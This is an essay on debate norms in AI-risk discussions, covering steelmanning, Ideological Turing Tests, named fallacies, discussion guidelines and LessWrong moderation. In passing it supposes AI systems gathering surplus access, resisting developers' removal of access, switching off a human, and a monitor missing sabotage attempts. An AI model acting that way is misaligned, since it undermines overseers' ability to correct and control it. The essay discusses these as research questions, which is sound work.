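This is the most useful of the three for a researcher because experiments bear on it. One could train models on longer tasks and see whether they start collecting more access than they need. But the claim no longer involves desires, "cannot" has become "will probably not", and the conclusion now covers only systems trained in a certain way. The sceptic might reject even the first sentence, so refuting the steelman would give them no reason to change their mind.

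### The case for keeping steelmanning niche

Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks people steelman far too readily. He argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes its mistakes harder to notice and its real reasons harder to understand. He would rather people who disagree try to learn about the subject, look for cruxes and try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests. People pass, in his sense, if they get the other side's beliefs and reasoning right, whether or not they can imitate its jargon. He still finds steelmanning useful for thinking up new arguments.

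Bensinger is more critical of "charity", because people use the word for working out what someone meant, for improving what they said and for being nice to them, often without saying which. They can then dismiss an accurate summary as "uncharitable" merely because it makes a view look absurd. He grants that the vagueness may have been socially useful, since it lets people abandon a false view with little embarrassment by saying they had meant the better one all along.

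Yudkowsky was one of two well-known figures who objected to steelmanning before Bensinger did. In a 2016 comment that Bensinger quotes, he called the Ideological Turing Test the proper tool for communication. He wrote that steelmanning is for someone who has met only a garbled version of an idea, such as quantum mechanics as told by the New Age author Deepak Chopra, and wonders what a competent person would say. Steelmanning someone you respect therefore implies you think they are no better than the garbled version. The following year he added that it is false to pretend people have a good argument when they don't.

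Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that he found it "very unsatisfying" to engage with steelman versions of his arguments, "which rarely resemble my actual views". He is one of the few people in AI safety to have said publicly how accurately others restated their arguments. The quoted remark is general, though, and in it he names no particular restatement that a reader could compare with the original.

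A LessWrong user suspected that both men were generalising from an unusual position, because they are experts with carefully worked-out views and most people who argue with them know less than they do. Someone reading outside their own specialism has often seen only a garbled version of an argument, which is when Yudkowsky recommends steelmanning.

### The case for fixing arguments

Zack M. Davis argues the opposite of Bensinger in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis points out that the Ideological Turing Test measures how well you can model someone else's model of the world, but you usually want to know about the world itself. Davis could not pass for a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and regards this as a real gap in understanding but not one worth the time to fill. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass a test before they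 speak, because that would make it harder to point out mistakes.

Anyone who wants the truth, on the other hand, will improve arguments without being told. If a critic's objection has a flaw but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, you miss that weakness by rebutting only the flawed version. Davis compares this to programming, where you often accept a colleague's suggested change to your code with alterations of your own. Programmers find this so ordinary that they have no name for it.

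Davis would still ask for a restatement in some cases, mainly from people who keep misrepresenting what they have heard, but needing to ask is a sign that the conversation is going badly. In a later review of the post, Davis complained that the community had reversed itself. In 2008 the writer Steven Kaas had advised anyone interested in the truth to fix their opponents' arguments for them, and by 2017 Yudkowsky was reminding people that he and Karnofsky were "on record" against the practice. Davis treats the reminder as a mere appeal to authority, which is a little unfair because Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the same message.

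In the replies, one commenter thought steelmanning was suited to evaluating positions, because finding out whether a claim is true requires the best case for and against it. The commenter thought the Ideological Turing Test was better suited to dealing with people, because you need to know what somebody thinks to persuade them or negotiate with them. The same commenter admitted that, after a quick rereading, they couldn't state Davis's own case well enough to pass the test. Another asked how anyone could strengthen an idea without first understanding it, which would make passing the test a prerequisite for steelmanning.

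But an incomplete understanding can sometimes be enough. A commenter on Bensinger's post recalled arguing about free will with a religious person for more than an hour. At the end, the religious person said that the commenter must be right in some sense, because humans have free will and God still knows the future, and that they had objected mainly to misleading details of the wording. If they had said this at the start, the two could have spent the hour on their real disagreement.

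Alignment researchers also have a particular reason to steelman sceptical arguments. People who find the first arguments for AI risk convincing tend to keep reading, while those who don't tend to leave, so the people who know the subject best are mostly those who were persuaded early. Good sceptical arguments may never get developed because the sceptics chose to spend their time on other things. Someone has to develop those arguments, and researchers who are worried about AI are often the only people who know enough to do it.

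### A bad argument for a true conclusion

Somebody might argue that this year's AI models won't cause a catastrophe because AI has no desires. Even if the argument is bad, the conclusion may well be right. METR's best guess was also that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because they weren't capable enough.

A critic who states the argument faithfully, refutes it and stops there could leave readers thinking the danger is high. Davis's method does better, because a critic who tries to repair the argument will find that the models' abilities are limited and keep the conclusion that the danger is not high.

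If the critic then credited the repaired argument to the sceptic, readers would expect the sceptic to grow more worried with every stronger model, because that argument relies on the models' limits. The actual sceptic won't, because they believe a far more capable system would have no desires either. In a 2016 comment, Yudkowsky gives a formula that avoids this confusion. You say that you disagree with the person's reason but accept the conclusion for a different one, and you ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may say it isn't, because the exact argument matters later, as it does here once the discussion turns to next year's models.

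### A steelman that replaces the opponent's view

Suppose a writer refutes the steelman about short training tasks and announces that the sceptics are wrong. Even if the refutation is sound, it doesn't answer the sceptics who talked about desires. The writer has replaced their claim, perhaps without noticing, with one that was easier to connect with alignment research. Showing the text to one of the sceptics would quickly reveal the substitution.

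Improving an argument can also be unfair to people who criticised the original. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), a philosophy paper, calls this an "iron man" and gives an example from the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Leslie Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor to square his party's opposition to tax rises with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts had outweighed his increases, a much more defensible point, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. Stahl had been right about what Cantor said, but the improved argument made her question look confused.

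The same thing could happen to the critic who used the chess program. If a bystander insists that sceptics "really mean" that training doesn't reward lasting power, the chess example seems to miss the point, even though it answered what the sceptic said. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives three other reasons for leaving a bad argument alone: the repaired version probably won't be relevant or succeed, the repair would take time that better topics need, or it would encourage the speaker to make more bad arguments.

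This case favours Bensinger, and Davis largely concedes it. Davis accepts that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and calls the Ideological Turing Test a "crucial remedy" for them. They still disagree mostly about how often this happens, which nobody seems to have counted. Forum authors can easily avoid the problem by saying whose argument is whose. The invented post on monitors does this by reporting what people "usually tell me" before introducing "a better argument for their side".

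Authors who want to win an argument have less reason to restate opposing views fairly. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, Younis (2026) tested faithful and inaccurate restatements experimentally and concluded that following the standards of fair argument may make people less persuasive.

### Results of actual tests

LessWrong held an Ideological Turing Test on diet in 2015. The organiser collected 13 short texts from vegetarians and meat-eaters, some of them written by people posing as the other group. 53 judges, 43 from LessWrong and ten from the organiser's local group, estimated the probability that each text was genuine. They were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The fake texts had a slightly higher average credibility than the genuine ones (59% compared with 55%), so the organiser declared that all the impostors had passed.

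The judges did worse than the writers. Under the organiser's scoring rule, answering 50% every time would have scored zero. The average judge scored −543, and only eight of the 53 scored above zero. The LessWrong judges averaged −448 and the local group −949, about the same as picking answers at random. Part of the problem was that the form offered only multiples of ten. One judge had written 40% or 60% to mean "not really sure" and afterwards thought 49% or 51% would have been more accurate.

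Academic tests are larger. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) asked 600 people for three reasons in favour of their own side of a British controversy and three that the other side might give. Another 1,200 people rated their agreement with the reasons without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed the main test if raters on the imitated side agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. It passed a second test if they chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

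| Writers of the imitations | Matched the genuine average | "Agree" or "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid vaccines | 54% | 49% |
| Leavers (for Brexit) | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers (against Brexit) | 66% | 44% |

The vegans' 32% is less of a failure than it looks, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had given for eating meat. Even a perfect imitator would have scored below 100% on the main test, because many genuine reasons must also fall below the average for genuine reasons.

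Brand and colleagues also helped the impostors by putting every reason into the first person and cutting the insults. One writer's remark about "idiots" who think a vaccine will make them magnetic became "I think I will become magnetic". The pass rates therefore measure whether people know their opponents' reasons, which is what Bensinger cares about, rather than whether they could fool anyone in conversation.

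Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* tested whether people could fool readers. In 2019, 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and half of them were lying. Another 746 people read 16 statements each and tried to pick out the fakes, for money. They did no better than chance, even with statements that claimed to come from their own party. Strong partisans lied as convincingly as moderates.

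Other researchers have found less understanding of opposing views. In 1972 Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War to write statements for both sides. According to Econlib, each side rejected more of the statements its opponents wrote on its behalf than of those its own members wrote. Yeomans, in *The straw man effect* (2022), asked partisans for the most common arguments for and against Barack Obama's health care law, and found that they had limited ability to describe their opponents' position. Politically sophisticated people were better at describing their own side's position but no better at describing the other's.

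These results conflict less than they seem to. Yeomans used software to compare imitations with genuine arguments, and his human participants were also poor at telling the two apart. In the test with Democrats and Republicans, one statistical model identified about 70% of the statements correctly, although readers could not. Imitations apparently differ from genuine arguments in ways that readers of a short text miss. The hour of questions that Caplan proposed might reveal these differences. None of these tests allowed questions, so they were much easier to pass than Caplan's.

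### Whether passing goes with better judgement

Caplan called the ability to pass the Ideological Turing Test a symptom of "objectivity and wisdom". None of these studies checked whether people who pass are right more often about anything else. A study could check this by giving forecasters the test and comparing their results with their Brier scores.

Brand and colleagues also studied what people think of their opponents. In the veganism group, 70% of those who passed the "agree" test denied that the other side was immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. But non-vegans passed that test far more often than vegans, and they may be less inclined to see diet as a moral failing, which could explain the gap. On the main test, where both sides passed equally often, the figures were 58% and 56%. People who spent more time reading about the subject or discussing it with opponents were no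 more likely to pass.

Arguing for the other side can change what people believe without improving their judgement. In an experiment with 203 people, those who wrote in defence of a view they opposed shifted their own position by 0.91 standard deviations, and those who defended it in a debate shifted by 0.51. The shift was still there weeks later and didn't depend on whether their peers thought they had argued well. People moved away from their original views whichever side they had started on, so the shift can't be evidence that they were getting closer to the truth.

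In debates about AI risk, the best evidence comes from Rosenberg and colleagues' video calls between sceptics and worried participants, where people could immediately correct a mistaken summary of their views. Both sides learned to summarise each other well but hardly changed their estimates of the risk.

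## Names for bad arguments in debates about AI risk

LessWrong users have names for many common errors in arguments, so a commenter can object to a long post with two words, such as "weak man". Philosophers coined some of these names, and Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander coined or spread most of the others.

Several examples below come from the dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth.

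### Seven common charges

| Term | Origin | Error | Test of whether the charge is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motte-and-bailey | Nicholas Shackel, 2005 | Promoting a bold claim but defending only a modest one when challenged | Would the speaker be content if everyone accepted only the modest claim? |
| Isolated demand for rigor | Alexander, 2014 | Holding an unwelcome claim to a standard one doesn't apply elsewhere | Has the speaker accepted similar claims on weaker evidence? |
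| Fully general counterargument | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Making an objection that would work against any claim | Would the objection apply just as well if the claim were true? |
| Proving too much | An old term in logic | Using reasoning that would also establish something false | Do the same steps lead to a false conclusion in a case with no relevant difference? |
| Weak man | Older, but Alexander spread it in 2014 | Refuting a bad argument that few opponents make, as if it were typical | How many opponents make it, and does the critic say so? |
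| Noncentral fallacy | Alexander, 2012 | Judging something by the typical members of a category it barely fits | Does the argument still persuade without the category's name? |
| Privileging the hypothesis | Yudkowsky, 2009 | Singling out one possibility with no evidence that favours it | What made it likelier than the alternatives before anyone raised it? |

In a medieval castle, the bailey was pleasant land that was hard to defend, and the motte was a dank tower to retreat to. Shackel used this image to criticise postmodernist philosophers, which RealClearInvestigations' *The Motte and Bailey* (2020) dates to 2005. In Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), Alexander takes some credit for popularising the term "motte and bailey".

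Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits in an EA Forum footnote that one of his own replies to critics is "motte-and-bailey adjacent". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence with strange goals would defeat humanity. If a critic answers that terrorists might use AI to kill everyone first, Harms replies that the title says only that everyone dies. He thinks this is fair because both dangers support the book's call for a ban on research into more capable AI. He passes the test in the table as far as the ban goes, since he would welcome a supporter who feared only terrorists. But that supporter would still have no reason to accept the book's account of what AI systems will want. Kendiukhov (2025) avoids the confusion in *The statement "IABIED" is true* by asking separately whether the book's arguments are sound and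 whether its title is true.

*Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), an essay by Alexander reprinted by Slate Star Codex Abridged, illustrates the isolated demand for rigor with the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief. When ranchers want their cows back, Heraclitus says that nobody remains the same person over time, so nobody can own anything, but he still expects the bank to return his deposits. Harms makes a similar complaint about the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book and called its authors overconfident. Bentham's Bulldog himself put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, so he was over 97% sure that the catastrophe would not happen. Harms's complaint is partly fair, because Bentham's Bulldog had written that an unpredictable future counts against extreme confidence in either direction. Yudkowsky may be more extreme, though, since Harms guesses that he is about 99%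 sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment.

People who think the risk is high sometimes accuse doubters of normalcy bias, the tendency to expect life to go on as usual. This accusation is a fully general counterargument because it works equally well against doubts about disasters that never came. To make it a real objection, the accuser would have to show where the bias affected the doubter's reasoning.

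Debaters can also attack a weak man, a foolish position that some people on the other side hold but most don't. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths were a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but had been held back. A critic who quotes this to discredit everyone who thinks the risk is low has refuted very few of them. *What are the limits of the weak man* includes a scale from Caplan that grades such criticism by how many people on the other side hold the foolish position. But Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) makes an exception for people harmed by an unrepresentative member of a group, who may complain about that member even if the complaint reflects badly on the rest. Someone worried about Andreessen's influence on policy can therefore criticise him fairly, as long as they don't present him as typical.

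*The Central Fallacy* recounts that Alexander's noncentral fallacy dates from 2012, when he called it the worst argument in the world. One of his examples is "Martin Luther King was a criminal". King did break laws, but the word "criminal" makes people think of thieves. Similarly, some sceptics dismiss worries about AI by calling the people who have them a doomsday cult. Without the word "cult", this may amount to saying that these people predict a disaster and spend a lot of time together, which is a poor reason to ignore them. If a sceptic could show that the group punishes dissent, the argument would have some force without the word and would not be a fallacy.

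To explain privileging the hypothesis, Yudkowsky imagines detectives with no leads on a murder in a large city, one of whom suggests discussing whether a particular resident did it. Someone who thinks the AI risk is low may similarly suggest that a superintelligence would keep humans alive because it found them interesting. It could have that motive, but it could also have countless others. The suggestion deserves attention only if there is evidence for it, such as findings that training on human writing gives models a lasting interest in people.

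### Reference class tennis

Forecasting from a reference class, a set of past cases, is often called the outside view, in contrast to reasoning from the details of the new case. *The Outside View isn't magic* describes how disputes over the outside view turn into reference class tennis, in which each side insists that an example does or doesn't belong in the class.

Yudkowsky defined "reference class tennis" more narrowly in a 2012 exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who thought advanced AI might resemble Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. By his definition, the players each favour a different class of past cases, AI differs more from those cases than they differ from one another, and the players cite their classes to end the discussion. One LessWrong user objected that nobody can play tennis correctly under this definition, and that Yudkowsky was playing too, because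 he had put AI in the class of problems best solved by ignoring how similar things turned out.

The same sort of dispute arose over Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They wrote that history is full of catastrophic risks that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replied that history is also full of catastrophes that never happened, such as the famine Malthus predicted and the Y2K computer bug. The reviewer added that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but granted that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

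The choice of reference class can decide the forecast. Suppose that none of 100 major technologies has wiped out humanity. The rule of succession, a standard way to avoid concluding that the risk is zero, adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases, so the estimated risk from a new technology is 1/102, or about 1%. Now suppose that a much more capable species moved into another's territory 12 times and displaced it nine times. The same rule gives 10/14, or about 71%. These counts are invented, but better ones wouldn't settle whether AI is more like a technology or a species. As *Multitudinous outside views* points out, forecasters need some idea of which events are similar before they can choose a class.

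Both classes also have flaws. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so the first count would be zero however dangerous technologies were. The species count probably omits many peaceful cases, since rats and pigeons thrive alongside humans. Displacement can also stop well short of extinction, and no displaced species designed its rival, whereas humans design AI systems.

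The two sides could make progress by agreeing on why the past cases turned out as they did. New technologies may have been safe because they had no aims of their own and people could fix them after accidents. Capable species may have displaced others because they wanted the same resources and nobody could correct them. Researchers can test whether AI systems gather more resources than their tasks need, and whether developers can reliably correct them.

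Such tests can shift the forecast even if nobody abandons their class. A forecaster who gives the technology class a weight of 80% and the species class 20% would put the risk at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 71%, or about 15%. Suppose testers then find that stronger models more often try to keep access that developers are taking away, and that this result is three times as likely if the species comparison is the better guide. The odds in favour of the technology class fall from 4:1 to 4:3, and the forecast rises to about 31%. An equally strong result in favour of the technology class would instead lower the forecast from 15% to about 6%.

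Events settled Todd's choice between two trends in AI progress, but nobody can wait for events to settle whether AI will kill everyone. Forecasters can at least show the full spread of reference classes instead of one favourite. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects a range of them for this purpose, while acknowledging that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

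In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance of passing each, for a combined chance of 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74%.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames such failures on three errors:

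- Forecasters don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened.
- They overlook other routes to the outcome that skip a stage.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

He thought the markets' 74% implied that Trump had about a 90% chance of passing one of his two remaining stages and an 80% chance of passing the other. With those figures, and 50% for each of the first four stages, Silver's total would have been 4.5%, nearly three times as high. The markets' figures suggest that Silver had not allowed for how strong a candidate would have to be to pass four stages, though Trump's victory alone doesn't show that 2% was wrong.

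Multiplying conditional probabilities is not itself a mistake, and one LessWrong commenter jokingly named the belief that it is the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% by multiplying the following probabilities.

| For misaligned AI to kill or disempower everyone | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% |
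| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| No near miss leads people to shut them down | 40% |
| The AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew of the fallacy and said he had conditioned each step on the ones before it, but Harms still accuses him of all three errors. Harms's best point is about the third row. Bentham's Bulldog expected better methods to work partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but the second row already assumes that such training failed. If removing that reason cut his confidence in better methods from 70% to 50%, his total would rise to 4.3%.

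Harms is less convincing on other routes to disaster. He mentions deliberate misuse of AI, but the 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and Bentham's Bulldog estimated misuse separately at 8%. To illustrate his point about middling probabilities, Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the coming century because 99% sounds reasonable. Together, those yearly estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction. The example shows that staged arguments can exaggerate a risk as well as play it down.

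Harms also multiplies the probabilities of stages. To dispute the 60% chance that people would shut the AI down, he lists five things that would all have to go right, and notes that if each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only about one in three. This is legitimate, but it means that his real disagreement is with the blogger's numbers.

An accusation of the multiple stage fallacy is fair when the critic can say which probability is wrong, why, and roughly how the total would change. Otherwise the critic may just dislike the total. Yudkowsky failed this test when he called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier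 ones and had said so in a footnote. He gave the main alternative route, physically reviving the body, less than a 0.1% chance. He had wanted cryonics to work, and he had decided what probability would make him sign up before he did the calculation. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to adjust later probabilities enough when imagining that earlier steps succeeded, but he pointed out that businesses routinely and fairly accurately predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step.

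Sceptics can make the same charge against arguments for high risk. In the dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a pessimist says that two dozen things may change once AI becomes stronger than humans, and that developers won't handle all of them on the first try. The optimist calculates that if developers have an independent 95% chance of handling each change, they have only a 29% chance of handling all 24. For a 90% chance overall, they would need 99.6% on each. The optimist then accuses the pessimist, in effect, of proving too much. By the same reasoning, nobody could build a program that draws pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds and colours right, but such programs exist. The comparison is only partly fair, because the developers of those programs could fail many times, whereas the pessimist fears that developers of superhuman AI would get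 no second try. But it does show that the number of problems matters little if one solution fixes many of them.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error of adding up too many routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total risk of 40%. Someone who thought the overall risk was 10% would have to give each route a chance of about 1%, which may feel overconfident.

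Authors also choose how many stages to use. Bentham's Bulldog used five and Harms wanted two. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) has three open questions. An easy check is to estimate the answer with fewer stages or none. If the result differs a lot, as it did for the superforecasters who worked through Carlsmith's premises, the author should recheck the individual probabilities.

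### When a label replaces the argument

Such names can save time. Someone who knows what a weak man is can notice one in their own draft, and can point one out without a long explanation. A name can also make a complaint seem less personal. Alexander wrote the noncentral fallacy post under the name Yvain, and an admirer registered a web address for the term so that people who met it in an argument would believe it was a "real thing". Another reader joked that logical fallacies are bad and the noncentral fallacy is a logical fallacy, which is the form of argument the post criticises.

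The joke illustrates the main objection, which is that critics can put an argument in a bad category without showing what is wrong with it. *Defending the non-central fallacy* proposes that critics should show both that an argument matches the pattern and that it stops being persuasive once restated in that form. A commenter on the dialogue about stages thought that LessWrong users had too often skipped Yudkowsky's explanation of the multiple-stage fallacy and remembered only its name.

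Yudkowsky had warned of a related danger in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, which *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* dates to 4 April 2007. He knew a man who learned that experts are overconfident, decided not to trust them, and then made an elaborate, doubtful forecast of his own. Yudkowsky told him that clever people are good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of being a clever arguer, without pointing to any flaw. Yudkowsky called this a fully general counterargument. He also cited research by Taber and Lodge in which people who knew more about politics were more prone to such biases. This supports his warning only indirectly, because Taber and Lodge studied political knowledge rather than knowledge of biases. A commenter found few other studies showing the effect.

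Labels also make arguments harder to follow for people who don't know them. A machine learning researcher accused of "reference class tennis" has to find and read an old comment thread before replying, and may reasonably decide not to bother. Plain language takes only a little longer. Any researcher can answer the complaint "You count reinforcement learning as a reason for hope after assuming that it failed", which is also more precise than "multiple-stage fallacy".

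### A comment on the LeCun and Russell debate

In 2019 the Alignment Forum published a transcript of a Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other AI researchers. They disagreed about whether an AI system without a human-like drive for power could still turn against people. Russell described a simple model in which the machine's best strategy was to switch off the human, even though it had no built-in emotions.

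One commenter wanted to make a book about metaphors mandatory reading "for these people". The commenter wrote that reference class tennis and reasoning by analogy were comforting only because anyone stupid enough to argue that way might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous. A moderator moved the comment so that it appeared only on LessWrong.

The moderator wanted the Alignment Forum to be useful to everyone relevant to AI alignment, and thought the comment might reflect a valid objection: that the problem called for a different style of reasoning. But explaining why would take a long time, and it is much easier to post a quick dismissal or score points against outsiders than to persuade them. Many alignment researchers also think other researchers' approaches have basic flaws, and if they all said so under every post, few would want to take part. The moderator therefore favoured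 discussing those flaws separately and more carefully.

The commenter agreed and explained that the comment was meant only for LessWrong. Another user agreed but admitted to "screaming internally" while reading the debate. A third said that Bengio had argued well and that Russell's sarcasm could easily have derailed the discussion. The original comment hadn't said which reference class was wrong or suggested a better one, so LeCun would have had nothing to answer.

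## Written discourse guidelines and LessWrong moderation disputes

Moving a comment, as the moderator did after the debate between LeCun and Russell, is one of the milder ways to enforce a discussion norm. In early 2023, two LessWrong authors tried to write such norms down. The site's moderators also argued for years with one commenter about how far anyone may go in enforcing them, and banned him in August 2025.

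### Sabien's guidelines

*Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (Sabien, 2023) has eleven guidelines. The first, Guideline 0, is to expect good discussion to take effort. When people object that they would never comment if they had to try that hard, Sabien often answers "correct, thank you". The other ten concern a writer's own claims, other people's words or other people's motives. The examples below are invented.

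| Subject | Guidelines | Instead of | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's own claims | Say nothing plainly false (1). Separate observations from inferences (2). Give a rough level of confidence (3). Make claims clear and falsifiable, or admit that you can't (4). Don't exploit loose categories or use a motte-and-bailey (9). | "Monitors don't work." | "My monitor missed 38 of 100 attempts. I'm 70% sure that a bigger one would miss some too." |
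| Other people's words | Separate what someone said from what you think it implies (7). Let people restate or withdraw a point (8). | "So you'd scrap all monitors." | "You said monitors miss sabotage. I take that to mean you'd scrap them. Is that right?" |
| Other people's motives | Aim for convergence on truth, and act as if others do too (5). Keep at least two explanations in mind (6). Hold yourself to the highest standard when describing what others think or want (10). | "You're hiding your data." | "Either you don't want to share the data or you missed my request." |

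Guidelines 3 and 4 restate the conventions on credences and on saying what would change one's mind. The argument for guideline 8 is that people have no incentive to correct a clumsy first wording if critics will hold them to it anyway. Guideline 10 allows a writer to suggest that someone is lying or confused, but the writer should quote the evidence and name a fair test that would clear the person. Sabien doubts that even a fifth of the straw men he has come across were deliberate, because he thinks people hear one claim, jump to another without noticing, and attack the second.

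A guideline in Sabien's sense is weaker than a rule. A writer can be right to break one, but should have a reason and be willing to give it. A polite request to follow one, such as "did you mean that literally?", should be taken as friendly by default.

Sabien made the list by naming 13 people whose writing he admired, including Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator. He then noted what they did, by his estimate, two to ten times as often as the median LessWrong user. He published no counts, so the list reflects one attentive reader's view of good writing and is not evidence that people who follow it reach more accurate conclusions.

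### Bensinger's version and the standing of both lists

Rob Bensinger liked Sabien's post but thought of the basics differently, so he wrote *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (Bensinger, 2023). Like Sabien, he asks writers to put numbers on their uncertainty and to separate what someone said from what they meant. He also tells them to focus on cruxes and to check whether they could pass the other side's Ideological Turing Test.

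Sabien focuses mostly on how sentences are worded, while Bensinger says more about the conditions for good discussion. He thinks people should answer arguments with arguments, never with threats or by publishing private details. They should make it easy for others to tell how honest they are being, for instance by openly discussing when they would lie. They should also let someone dispute a single point without taking a side on everything else, and reward those who bet or register predictions in advance.

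A later reviewer found some of this advice too obvious to help anyone and some of it too strict. Bensinger says never to steer people towards falser beliefs, but the reviewer might want to move someone from a true but empty account to a useful one that is slightly less accurate.

Neither list is official. Bensinger warned that readers might not agree that all of his guidelines were good ideas. A moderator featured Sabien's post on the site but declined to endorse it as the norms of LessWrong, saying only that anyone doing "rationalist discourse" should know each idea and use it at least sometimes. One reader compared the post to a sign somebody had put up in a shared garden, which newcomers would assume they had to obey. That worry has some basis, since LessWrong's guide for new users links to both lists. Others objected that Sabien had blocked some people who disagreed with him about norms,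 including Zack M. Davis, and that those people couldn't reply under the post.

### The dispute over "convergence"

Davis replied elsewhere on the site in *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*. The comparison makes sense for a prediction market, where the price becomes accurate because people who think it is wrong bet against it, and any agreement that results is a by-product. Traders who tried to bring their opinions closer to the price would hold back information that could correct it.

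The same can happen between two people. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at even odds on some claim. Ann sees evidence that multiplies the odds by four, which takes her to 80%. Ben sees independent evidence that multiplies them by two thirds, which takes him to 40%. Settling on the midpoint would put them both at 60%, but if they share their evidence, the odds become 4 × 2/3, or 8 to 3, and both should give the claim a probability of about 73%.

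In his longer explanation, Sabien writes that two people who disagree should each try to see more of what is true, and agreement will follow. They may be tempted to converge with each other instead, but he rejects settling on a midpoint between their views. One reader asked what the word "convergence" added, since they could think of no way to aim for truth without also aiming to converge on it.

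The second half of guideline 5, about treating others as truth-seekers, is more substantial than the first. Sabien thinks that misunderstandings far outnumber real bad faith, so he recommends giving people one or two more chances than one normally would. Markets don't need this assumption because traders lose money on their mistakes whatever their motives, but commenters lose very little, so readers eventually have to decide whether a critic is trying to help. When someone asked whether the moderators shared Sabien's view, one person replied that guideline 5 was a fine description of discussion "between allies", and that the short version should have mentioned the exception for when evidence of bad faith accumulates.

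### Votes, blocks, rate limits and bans

Most enforcement on LessWrong is by vote. In 2018 the site's team also let authors moderate the discussion under their own posts (*[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* (2018)). Authors can delete a comment, with or without a public notice, or block a user from one post or from all their posts. They needed 100 karma to do this on their personal blogs and 2,000 on posts that the site promotes to its front page. The site has since lowered the personal blog requirement to 50. Authors also choose a label for their moderation style, from "Easy Going" to "Reign of Terror".

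The LessWrong team wanted its best authors to feel safe on the site and hoped different moderation styles would compete. It also wanted Yudkowsky on the site, and he would only repost his writing there if he could delete comments.

The user Said Achmiz called untraceable deletions dangerous and asked for a public log of moderators' and authors' actions, which LessWrong later built. In 2025 another user, Wei Dai, objected to letting authors block commenters, because authors must then judge their critics fairly just when they are most likely to be biased. The reply was that a blocked critic can still write a separate post. Wei Dai answered that this makes criticism harder to find, and that blocks must discourage some criticism if authors benefit from them.

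Moderators can act across the whole site by warning users, limiting how often they comment, or banning them. A ban also takes away a user's votes.

### Warnings and the 2023 ruling

Achmiz, who had asked for real examples of double crux that anyone could read online, is known for such requests. Moderators first warned him about his manner in 2017. He replied that the site wasn't worth the care over tone that they wanted from him. In 2018 they gave him an official warning for demanding a lot of explanation from authors and offering little in return, and threatened to suspend him for a month if he did it again.

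In April 2023 a conflict between Achmiz and Sabien, two of the users who drew the most complaints, spread over several threads. Raymond Arnold, the moderator who posts as Raemon, thought that each was trying to be a good member of a kind of community that LessWrong was not trying to be. He ruled that each could write two more comments and would then be suspended until agreeing to change his behaviour, accept technical limits, or stop commenting on other people's posts.

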